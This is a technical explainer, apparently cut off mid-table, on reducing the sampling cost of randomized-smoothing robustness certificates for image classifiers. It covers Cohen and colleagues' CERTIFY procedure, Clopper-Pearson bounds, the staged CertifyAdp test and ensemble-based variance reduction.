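# Reducing the Sampling Cost of Randomized-Smoothing Certification

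## 2019: certification with a fixed budget of 100,000 noisy samples

Randomized smoothing is a way of proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the majority vote as the answer. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change that provably leaves the answer unchanged. The proof is statistical, so its strength and the computation it requires both depend on the number of noisy copies. Most researchers still use a 2019 procedure as their baseline, which runs the network about 100,000 times per input. Many later studies have looked for ways to reduce that number.

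An attacker can usually take an image x that a network classifies correctly and find an adversarial perturbation, a change δ so small that x + δ looks just like x to a person but the network assigns it to another class. Researchers proposed many heuristic defences, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Some researchers therefore turned to certified defences, which come with a proof covering every perturbation up to some size, including those from attacks not yet invented. Size here usually means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

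### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already derived a loose guarantee of this kind from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) replaced it with the tightest possible guarantee and gave the method its present form.

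Start with any network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns, at an input x, the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ falls on every coordinate of x:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has a norm of about 97, while the certified perturbations have norms around 0.5 or 1.

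Suppose that f returns the class c_A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and that p_A is above one half. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ, and the probability of c_A can fall. Nothing is known about f except p_A, so the proof must bound this fall for the worst network consistent with p_A. An argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful statistical tests, shows that this network divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns c_A only on the side that δ points away from.

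Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a flat boundary to leave a share p_A of that curve on the c_A side, it must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. After the push, the probability of c_A under the worst network is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half for as long as

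‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

and the right-hand side is the certified radius.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability, p_B, and equals (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B ≤ 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. This avoids a second estimate and reduces the radius only slightly, because most of the remaining votes typically go to a single runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues observed.

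The formula assumes nothing about the architecture of f, so the method works on networks far too large for other kinds of proof. But the network's predictions must remain stable under heavy noise, which in practice requires training on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of this training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on 63.4% of test images when the base classifier was trained with noise, and on 8.4% when it was not.

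The certified radius is tight only in the sense that nobody can prove a larger one from p_A alone. A particular network may well be more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. A certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and that an image an attacker has already altered can receive one too.

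### CERTIFY, step by step

For a neural network, p_A cannot be computed exactly and must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, CERTIFY, does this in two batches.

CERTIFY runs f on a small first batch, usually 100 noisy copies, and takes the class with the most votes as its guess at the top class. The votes are usually so concentrated that 100 copies are enough.

CERTIFY then discards those votes and draws n new noisy copies, usually n = 100,000. It counts the votes k for the guessed class and uses k to compute a lower bound L on that class's probability. If L is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise it abstains.

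The algorithm computes the bound from a fresh batch because a class that wins a small vote in the first batch may owe the win partly to lucky draws, and reusing those draws could inflate the bound. The bound's confidence level is guaranteed only if the class is fixed before the counting starts. Guessing the wrong class does not affect soundness, because a class that is not the true top class has a probability of at most one half. L then exceeds one half only in the rare event that the bound fails, so the algorithm nearly always abstains.

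Clopper and Pearson published the bound in 1934. Given k votes out of n, L is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. The failure probability α is usually 0.001. Software computes L as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The bound uses no large-sample approximation and is conservative at every n.

If an input's guessed class gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, its raw share is 0.99, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 0.989, and the certified radius is 2.29σ, or 0.57 at σ = 0.25. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ, so the uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%.

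Predicting with the smoothed classifier takes much less computation than certifying its predictions, because computing the certified radius requires many more samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm, PREDICT, only has to establish that the leading class is ahead of the second. With 100 noisy copies of each image, it took 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet, the standard large benchmark with a thousand classes, and reached 65% accuracy.

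### What it costs

One certificate takes 100,100 forward passes. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that speed would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. That is about five billion forward passes for one network at one noise level.

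Faster hardware has not solved the problem, because the networks have grown too. On an A100, a data-centre card, Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the same kind of 110-layer network, and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. Small devices take longer because they can process few copies at once. The 110-layer network took 91.8 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and cameras. On a Raspberry Pi 4, even SqueezeNet, a deliberately small network, needed 690.9 seconds.

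Certification takes even longer with larger base models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. On ImageNet the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. Together they certified 71% of test images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for the 2019 ResNet-50. They take 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for each noisy copy, 10,000 copies take about four hours; if it is the time for a whole batch, they take about eight minutes. Either way, 100,000 copies would take ten times as long, and Carlini and colleagues cut the ImageNet budget to 10,000 copies and the test set to 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 they kept 100,000 copies, which take about two minutes per certificate at their throughput of 825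 images per second.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on certificates that need no sampling, reports that these computational demands have limited most evaluations of randomized smoothing to 1,000 test images or fewer. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), where the noise level varies from input to input, the most computationally demanding part of training was certifying a full dataset at three noise levels. For ImageNet, the researchers spread that step over 128 GPUs. Cullen and colleagues point out that the work is easy to divide because no noisy copy depends on any other. Dividing it shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

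### Why n has to be large

There are two separate reasons, and they matter for different inputs.

Because of sampling error, the lower bound is below the observed share of votes. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. At a 90% vote share, the gap is about 0.125 with 100 samples and about 0.003 with 100,000.

The other reason is that the number of samples, n, caps the radius that can be certified, and this cap takes effect on the inputs where the network does best. If all n votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound L is the p for which pⁿ = α, so L = α^(1/n) and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). No vote can certify a larger radius, even if the true p_A is 1 and the true radius is infinite. With α = 0.001, the cap is about 1.5σ for n = 100, 2.5σ for n = 1,000 and 3.8σ for n = 100,000.

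The formula gives the following radii, in multiples of σ, for three kinds of vote:

| Samples n | All votes agree | 99% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.21 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 2.29 | 1.26 |
| p_A known exactly | no limit | 2.33 | 1.28 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about 0.03σ to the certified radius of an input with 90% of the votes, and 0.6σ if the vote is unanimous. The radius of a unanimous input keeps growing with more samples, but reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 votes and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. A fixed budget of 100,000 is therefore wasteful for many inputs and too small for a few, which later led researchers to choose n separately for each input.

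Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against a radius r. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The curve slopes down gently and then drops to zero at the cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000. A larger σ raises the cap but lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images and certified 49% at radius 0.5, while the one with σ = 1.00 was right on 44% and certified 12% at radius 3. Carlini and colleagues used a smaller budget on ImageNet, which lowers the cap at σ = 0.25 from 0.95 to 0.80.

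*LipNeXt* argues that a false-certificate rate of 0.1% is too high for security work and that lowering the failure probability α takes many more noisy images. The increase is smaller than this suggests, at least when the votes are unanimous. The number of samples needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from one error in a thousand to one in a million doubles it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed as they varied α. Still, no finite number of samples brings α to zero.

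### Finding the largest radius, or deciding one

CERTIFY computes how large a radius can be proved for an input. Many users only want to know whether the input passes at a target radius r that they fix in advance, perhaps to meet a safety requirement. Since the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the input passes at r when p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), so the task reduces to testing whether an unknown probability lies above a known threshold.

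Testing whether an input can be certified at a single radius r can take far fewer samples. For r = σ, the threshold on p_A is 0.841, and 40 unanimous votes are enough to clear it at α = 0.001. For r = 2σ it takes 301 votes, and for r = 3σ about 5,100. If p_A is near 0.5, a few hundred votes would normally show that the input fails the test at r = σ. Only inputs whose p_A is close to the threshold need a large number of samples, but CERTIFY uses 100,000 passes on every input.

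The result of the narrower task is less reusable. One run of CERTIFY determines whether an input counts toward certified accuracy at every radius, whereas a yes or no at r = 0.5 leaves r = 0.75 open. A tenfold saving on the decision task is therefore not equivalent to a tenfold saving on the radius task, and papers do not always make clear which they report.

### What a saving can cost

Some samples are unnecessary, as in the easy decisions just described, and a better procedure can drop them without making the results worse. Cutting more samples than that leads to a smaller radius, more abstentions or a weaker guarantee.

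Radius is the easiest loss to measure. It is commonly summarized by the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over a test set, counting zero for every input that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted ACR in *MACER* because certified-accuracy curves can cross. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, their model had higher certified accuracy than a rival up to radius 0.5 but lower at 0.75. ACR equals the area under the curve, so it allows models to be compared by a single number.

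Average certified radius (ACR) needs careful interpretation when sample counts differ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that ACR depends heavily on inputs with nearly unanimous votes. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input increases ACR about as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another. The paper also shows that the sampling budget can determine which of two models has the higher ACR. In one example, σ = 1 and the test set is split evenly between two classes. One classifier is useless because it always returns the same class, while the other returns the right class on 90% of noisy copies of every input. With 50 samples, the useless classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it falls behind, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it leads again, 0.913 against 0.909. It stays ahead at larger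 budgets because its radii keep growing with n, while the other classifier's level off at 1.28. Using fewer samples lowers ACR mainly by shrinking the radii of the inputs that were already safest. Work from 2023 onward has measured how fast ACR falls, but someone who needs only a modest radius may lose much less than that drop suggests.

CERTIFY and PREDICT abstain on inputs where the top class has only a weak majority. To return a result, CERTIFY needs at least 66 votes for the guessed class with 100 samples, but only about 50.5% of the votes with 100,000. On ImageNet, PREDICT abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues add that most of the abstentions at 100 samples fell on images the smoothed classifier would have gotten wrong anyway, so on ordinary data abstaining loses fewer correct predictions than the 12% rate suggests. The loss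 could be larger under attack. An adversary can look for a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the right class barely above one half, and PREDICT will then abstain at a high rate even though the smoothed classifier g has not changed its answer.

The strength of the guarantee is harder to see in a results table. CERTIFY offers a pointwise guarantee, meaning that for each input, however unusual, the probability of a false certificate is at most α, taken only over the noise the algorithm draws. A marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs from some distribution. Park and colleagues, who train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, prove a marginal guarantee. Their bound on p_A holds with a stated probability for a test input drawn from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate the predictor.

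Both kinds of guarantee can have the same figure, such as 99.9%, but mean quite different things. Under a marginal guarantee, the errors may be concentrated on one type of input. If one image in a thousand shows some rare object, every certificate for that object could be false and the guarantee would still hold. Rerunning the procedure does not help, because a network that predicts the vote from the clean image makes the same mistake each time, whereas CERTIFY draws new noise and has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding a false certificate on each run. Certificates are also meant for inputs from an attacker, who has no reason to draw them at random from the calibration distribution.

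## 2021: testing one target radius in stages and stopping early

CERTIFY draws 100,000 votes even when the first hundred show whether an input passes at the target radius. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) proposed CertifyAdp, which starts with a small batch of noisy copies and draws a larger one only if the small batch is inconclusive. The certificates keep the same pointwise guarantee, with the same failure probability. The paper reports an "up to 55-fold" reduction in samples, but only a threefold reduction at the largest radius it tests.

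Horváth and colleagues wanted the algorithm to offset the extra computation required by ensembles, which are base classifiers that average the outputs of several networks. The algorithm works equally well with a single network.

### Most inputs are far from the threshold

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, p_A has to reach the threshold Φ(r/σ), which is about 0.841. When p_A is 0.99, fewer than 100 votes are usually enough to confirm this, but it takes tens of thousands when p_A is 0.85.

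Few inputs are that close to the threshold. In one run at these settings on 500 CIFAR-10 images, CertifyAdp decided 84% of the images from 100 votes each and another 11.8% from a batch of 1,000. Only three images reached the final batch of 120,000.

### How the stages work

The user first fixes the target radius, the number of stages s, and a batch size for each stage. Horváth and colleagues mostly used four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies. The user also sets an error probability α for false certificates, as in CERTIFY, and an error probability β for giving up too early.

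CertifyAdp guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies and discards those votes, as CERTIFY does. It then draws the first batch, counts the votes for the guessed class, and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability. If the bound reaches Φ(r/σ), the algorithm certifies the input at r and stops.

If the lower bound is below the threshold, CertifyAdp computes an upper bound from the same votes. If the upper bound is also below the threshold, certification would almost certainly fail, so the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it draws the next, larger batch from scratch. An input still undecided after the last batch gets no certificate.

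For r = σ and α = β = 0.001, the four stages have these cut-offs:

| Noisy copies in the stage | Certify if the guessed class gets | Abort if it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 votes or more | 70 votes or fewer |
| 1,000 | about 88.1% or more | about 80.0% or less |
| 10,000 | about 85.4% or more | about 82.9% or less |
| 120,000 | about 84.5% or more | anything less |

An easy input with p_A = 0.99 will get about 99 of the first 100 votes, which gives a lower bound of about 0.90. That is above 0.841, so CertifyAdp certifies the input after 200 forward passes, including the 100 used to guess the class. An input with p_A = 0.55 also takes 200 passes. It gets about 55 votes, and because the upper bound of about 0.71 is below 0.841, the algorithm stops without certifying it.

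A borderline input with p_A = 0.85 has a true certified radius of 1.04σ, so it should pass. The batches of 100 and 1,000 yield about 85 and 850 votes, and both results are inconclusive. In the batch of 10,000, the input gets 8,500 votes on average but needs about 8,540, so it usually continues to the last batch. There it gets about 102,000 votes out of 120,000, above the roughly 101,400 required, and passes. By then CertifyAdp has used 131,200 forward passes, 31% more than CERTIFY.

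### Why repeated looks are unsafe

Computing CERTIFY's usual 99.9% bound after every batch and stopping as soon as it clears the threshold would break soundness. An ordinary confidence interval's coverage is guaranteed only at one sample size chosen in advance, as Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on monitoring survey experiments while the answers come in.

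Suppose that p_A is just below the threshold, so that any certificate would be false. Each test of the votes has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a bound that is too high. If that happens, the procedure stops and issues a false certificate. Otherwise it draws another batch and tests again, which adds another chance of error. With four independent batches, the chance of a false certificate can rise to almost 0.4%, and with 100 batches to 9.5%.

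If each look reuses the earlier votes, the results are correlated and the error grows more slowly, but still grows. Clinical trial statisticians have long known this problem. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the true error rate when researchers repeatedly apply a test with a nominal 5% error rate to accumulating data: 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with 1,000.

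With unlimited looks, the error rate reaches 100%, because the observed share keeps fluctuating around the true probability and eventually differs from it by more than any fixed number of standard errors. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh discuss this in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) for online experiments that compare two versions of a website, and add that 10,000 observations are enough to more than double the nominal error rate. Inputs just below the threshold matter a great deal for a certificate, because an attacker can search for them.

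### Dividing the error budget

CertifyAdp solves the problem with a Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if each of the s stages has at most an α/s chance of issuing a false certificate, the whole procedure has at most an α chance. With four stages and α = 0.001, every lower bound must hold with 99.975% confidence instead of 99.9%.

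Reducing α to α/4 raises the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius by only 20%. In the 100-copy stage of the example above, the input needs 96 votes instead of 95.

Horváth and colleagues prove that CertifyAdp certifies an input that is not robust at r with probability at most α, and aborts early on an input whose p_A reaches the threshold with probability at most β. The last of the s stages abstains on everything it cannot certify, so only the first s − 1 can abort early, and the upper bound in each of those gets an error allowance of β/(s − 1). A wrong abort loses a certificate but never creates a false one, so a user who cares more about speed than about a few lost certificates can raise β without weakening the guarantee against false certificates.

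The last part of the theorem ensures that the stricter bounds do not lower the cap on the certified radius. CERTIFY's lower bound for a unanimous vote, α^(1/n), becomes (α/s)^(1/n_s) in CertifyAdp's last stage, where n_s is the size of the last batch. Setting the two equal gives

n_s = n(1 − log_α(s)).

For n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and s = 4, this comes to about 120,070, which Horváth and colleagues round to 120,000.

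Drawing a fresh batch at every stage is simple but unnecessary, because the Bonferroni argument holds even when the stages share votes, provided the user fixes the sample sizes beforehand. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an algorithm that divides the error budget and keeps all earlier votes. If CertifyAdp had kept its earlier votes, the borderline input above would have taken 120,100 passes instead of 131,200. CertifyAdp would still have had to discard the 100 votes that choose the class.

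### Where the saving is large and where it is small

Horváth and colleagues tested CertifyAdp on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, with α = β = 0.001. The table shows results for an ensemble of ten 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and an ensemble of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The saving is relative to CERTIFY on the same ensemble, and the average includes the 100 copies used to guess the class.

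| Dataset | Target radius r | σ | r/σ | Average noisy copies | Saving | Images reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1,800 | 55.2× | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 5,500 | 18.1× | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 17,600 | 5.7× | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 15,600 | 6.4× | 9.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 2,300 | 43.0× | 0.8% |
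| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 5,000 | 20.1× | 2.6% |
| ImageNet | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 13,200 | 7.6× | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 10,300 | 9.7× | 5.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.50 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 32,100 | 3.1× | 24.0% |

The saving depends mostly on r/σ, because each batch size limits the radius that can be certified. At the stricter confidence level, the limit is 1.41σ for 100 copies, 2.40σ for 1,000, 3.14σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 120,000. At r = 3σ, the two smallest batches can only rule inputs out, so every certificate requires at least the batch of 10,000. At r = 3.5σ, every certificate requires all 120,000 copies, however robust the input is.

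Horváth and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse for a model whose p_A is close to 0.5 on most inputs. Such inputs are near the threshold for a small radius but far below the threshold for a large one, so the large radius would be quicker to decide.

The 55-fold figure is less solid than it looks, since it depends heavily on four images. They make up 0.8% of the test set, but because each took 131,200 noisy copies, they account for 58% of all the sampling. The CIFAR-10 results in the table also use a shortcut that skips half of the ensemble when the first five networks agree. When Horváth and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, three images reached the last stage instead of four, and the saving was 66.7-fold. None of those three images got a certificate, so more than half of the sampling in that run produced nothing. (The paper's table for this run has the headings for certified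 and abstained images the wrong way round.)

These savings count each noisy copy once, although up to ten networks process it, so the ensemble saves far less when compared with running CERTIFY on a single network. Single networks also benefit from the same four stages. At r = σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the saving was 20.4-fold for a network trained with ordinary noise and 33.9-fold for one trained with an extra penalty for inconsistent answers under noise. CERTIFY took 4.12 hours to process 500 images with one of these networks on an RTX 2080 Ti, and the measured speed-up reduces that to about seven minutes for the network trained with the penalty. At r = 0.75, both networks saved only between five- and sixfold.

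The choice of batch sizes makes a large difference. For the network trained with ordinary noise, at r = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues compared these schedules among others:

| Batch sizes | Saving |
|---|---|
| 50,000; 110,000 | 2.0× |
| 30,000; 60,000; 90,000; 120,000 | 3.1× |
| 100; 110,000 | 3.6× |
| 1,000; 110,000 | 10.3× |
| 100; 1,000; 10,000; 120,000 | 20.4× |
| 100; 800; 6,400; 24,000; 123,000 | 24.3× |

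Evenly spaced batches do badly because even the easiest input needs 30,000 votes. A single early check at 100 votes also does badly because every input it leaves undecided then uses the full budget. When each batch is about ten times the size of the previous one, easy inputs finish quickly, and the earlier inconclusive batches add only about a tenth to the votes needed for the next.

### What the user gives up

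CertifyAdp tests only one target radius, so it gives one point on the certified-accuracy curve and no average certified radius. Running it separately at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the CIFAR-10 ensemble would take about 25,000 noisy copies per image, a quarter of the number CERTIFY uses.

Searching for the largest radius that passes can also bring back the problem of repeated looks. If the user starts at a large radius and works down until one passes, every radius that is truly too large adds another chance of a false certificate. Working up from the smallest radius and stopping at the first failure avoids this, because a false certificate then requires an error at the first radius that is too large, which has probability at most α.

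CertifyAdp also fails to certify some borderline inputs that CERTIFY would certify. At r = σ, CERTIFY needs about 84.49% of the votes and CertifyAdp's last stage needs about 84.50%, so very few inputs fall between the two. Stopping early loses a few more, up to the limit set by β. In experiments with the four-stage schedule, certified accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of CERTIFY's, or two images out of 500, and was sometimes higher.

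Those were ordinary test images, few of which lie near the threshold. An attacker could submit inputs that do. The probability of a false certificate would still be at most α, but the algorithm would repeatedly reach its last stage, where it takes longer than CERTIFY.

Voráček raises two objections to the fixed schedule. First, if an input is still undecided after the last stage, CertifyAdp has to abstain, and the user cannot draw more samples because the procedure has already used its whole error budget. Second, the budget is divided evenly, so adding stages creates more opportunities to stop but makes every test stricter, which hurts small batches, such as those of 100, the most. Voráček also calls the method a heuristic. That fairly describes how the user picks the batch sizes, but the bound on false certificates is proven for any schedule fixed in advance. In his comparison, tests that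 allow stopping after any number of samples needed fewer noisy copies than CertifyAdp to decide the same radii.

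## 2021: ensembles whose votes vary less under noise

CertifyAdp reduces the number of samples but leaves p_A unchanged, and p_A limits the certifiable radius no matter how many samples are drawn. Horváth and colleagues raise p_A by replacing the base classifier with an ensemble of 3 to 10 networks. Each noisy copy then needs several forward passes, but the ensemble can certify inputs that one network could not certify even with unlimited sampling.

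### Raising p_A instead of estimating it better

A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Horváth and colleagues train k networks with the same architecture and training method, changing only the random seed. The ensemble runs all k networks on the same noisy copy, averages their logits for each class, and returns the class with the highest average. CERTIFY uses the ensemble as the base classifier f, so each noisy copy still yields one vote.

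Suppose three networks classify a noisy picture of a cat, and the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. The first network alone would vote for "dog", but the average difference is 0.2, so the ensemble votes for "cat". If this happens on many noisy copies, p_A rises.

More samples only bring the lower bound L closer to the network's existing p_A. At p_A = 0.90, going from 10,000 samples to infinitely many adds about 0.05σ to the radius, while raising p_A to 0.95 adds 0.36σ.

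*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) had already combined ensembles with randomized smoothing. Horváth and colleagues point out that it did not account for sampling error, so it gives no high-confidence certificates for individual inputs.

### How far the variance falls

The margin is the top class's logit minus a rival's logit. A noisy copy yields a vote for the top class when that class's margin over every rival is positive. Horváth and colleagues split the margin into a clean part and a noise part. The clean part is the margin on the unperturbed image, which differs between networks because of their random seeds. The noise part is the change in the margin that the noise causes.

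Let v be the variance of one of these parts for a single network, and let ζ be the correlation between any two members of the ensemble. Each pair then has covariance ζv. The variance of an average of k networks is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kv + k(k − 1)ζv] / k² = v · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

The ratio of the ensemble's variance to a single network's is therefore (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, or ζ + (1 − ζ)/k. It is 1/k for uncorrelated networks and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. As k grows, it approaches ζ, because averaging cannot remove fluctuations that all the networks share.

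Horváth and colleagues estimated the correlations from 50 small residual networks (ResNet20) at σ = 0.25. The correlation ζ was about 0 for the clean part and 0.82 for the noise part. An ensemble of ten such networks therefore reduces the variance of the clean part to 10% of its original value, but reduces the variance of the noise part only to 84%.

An ensemble of k networks achieves 1 − 1/k of the possible reduction, whatever the value of ζ. That is 67% with three networks, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The measured gains in average certified radius (ACR) follow these shares closely. For ResNet20s trained with noise, ACR rose from 0.434 with one network to 0.486 with three, 0.500 with five, 0.510 with ten and 0.517 with fifty. Three networks gave 63% of the gain from fifty, five gave 80% and ten gave 92%.

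### From variance to radius

If the average margin is positive, a smaller variance usually leaves fewer noisy copies with a negative margin, so p_A rises and the certified radius grows. If the average margin is negative, a smaller variance makes the ensemble wrong more consistently.

The variance ratio holds for margins of any distribution, provided the networks have the correlation structure described above. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, then gives a lower bound on p_A, also for any distribution. But the bound is loose. With one rival and an average margin of three standard deviations, it guarantees only p_A ≥ 0.889, while a Gaussian margin would give 0.9987.

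Horváth and colleagues assume Gaussian margins when they predict actual values of p_A and the radius. If there is one rival class and the margin has mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A is Φ(μ/s). The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is therefore σμ/s, so halving s doubles the radius.

They apply the model to one randomly chosen image with 1,000 noisy copies. Using fifty networks instead of one raises the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many copies for one network raises it by 28%. These figures are consistent with a p_A of roughly 0.7 for the single network and 0.9 for the ensemble. At p_A = 0.7, even unlimited sampling would add only about a third to the radius.

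This example probably overstates the gain a user should expect, because the model counts differences between training runs as part of the margin's spread. Once training ends, the clean part is fixed and only the noise part varies from vote to vote. In the one-rival formula, reducing the noise part alone increases the radius by 9% with ten networks and by at most about 10% with any number of networks. Averaging the clean part helps on images that a single network happens to handle badly and hurts on images that it handles unusually well.

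Horváth and colleagues checked the Gaussian model on 100 images with 1,000 noisy copies each. It fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and less well at σ = 1.0. A poor fit would not make the certificates unsound, since CERTIFY counts the ensemble's actual votes.

### Gains in certified radius

The next table compares each ensemble with its strongest member, using 100,000 noisy copies per image for both. The CIFAR-10 ensembles have ten 110-layer networks (ResNet110), and the ImageNet ensembles have three ResNet-50s. "Consistency" training penalizes inconsistent answers under noise, and "adversarial" training uses attacks on the smoothed classifier.

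| Dataset | σ | Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
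| ImageNet | 1.0 | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5% to 21%, but some of its CIFAR-10 gains are smaller. Its best ACR values, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, were records at the time. Ensembling contributed little to the CIFAR-10 record, improving on the ensemble's best member by only 1%.

Networks that already vote consistently under noise gain less from ensembling. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the ensemble raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 29.8% for networks trained only with noise, but from 37.2% to 38.8% for adversarially trained ones. The gain for noise-trained networks is much larger than the variation between seeds. Across 50 ResNet20s trained with noise at σ = 0.25, ACR averaged 0.435 with a standard deviation of 0.005, while groups of five averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

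Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), however, found in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that ordinary ensembles bring only marginal gains in certified robustness. They train the members to differ more from one another, which in effect lowers ζ. But different members help only if they are also good. Horváth and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a consistency-trained one and got an ACR of 0.572, against 0.546 for the better of the two. Adding a weaker third network reduced the ACR to 0.567.

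### More networks or more samples

Ten networks with 100,000 noisy copies take as many forward passes as one network with a million. Horváth and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and made a similar threefold comparison on ImageNet at σ = 1.0:

| Dataset and training | Networks | Noisy copies | ACR | Certified at 2σ | Certified at 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 22.4% | 3.8% |
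| CIFAR-10, noise only | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 29.8% | 0% |
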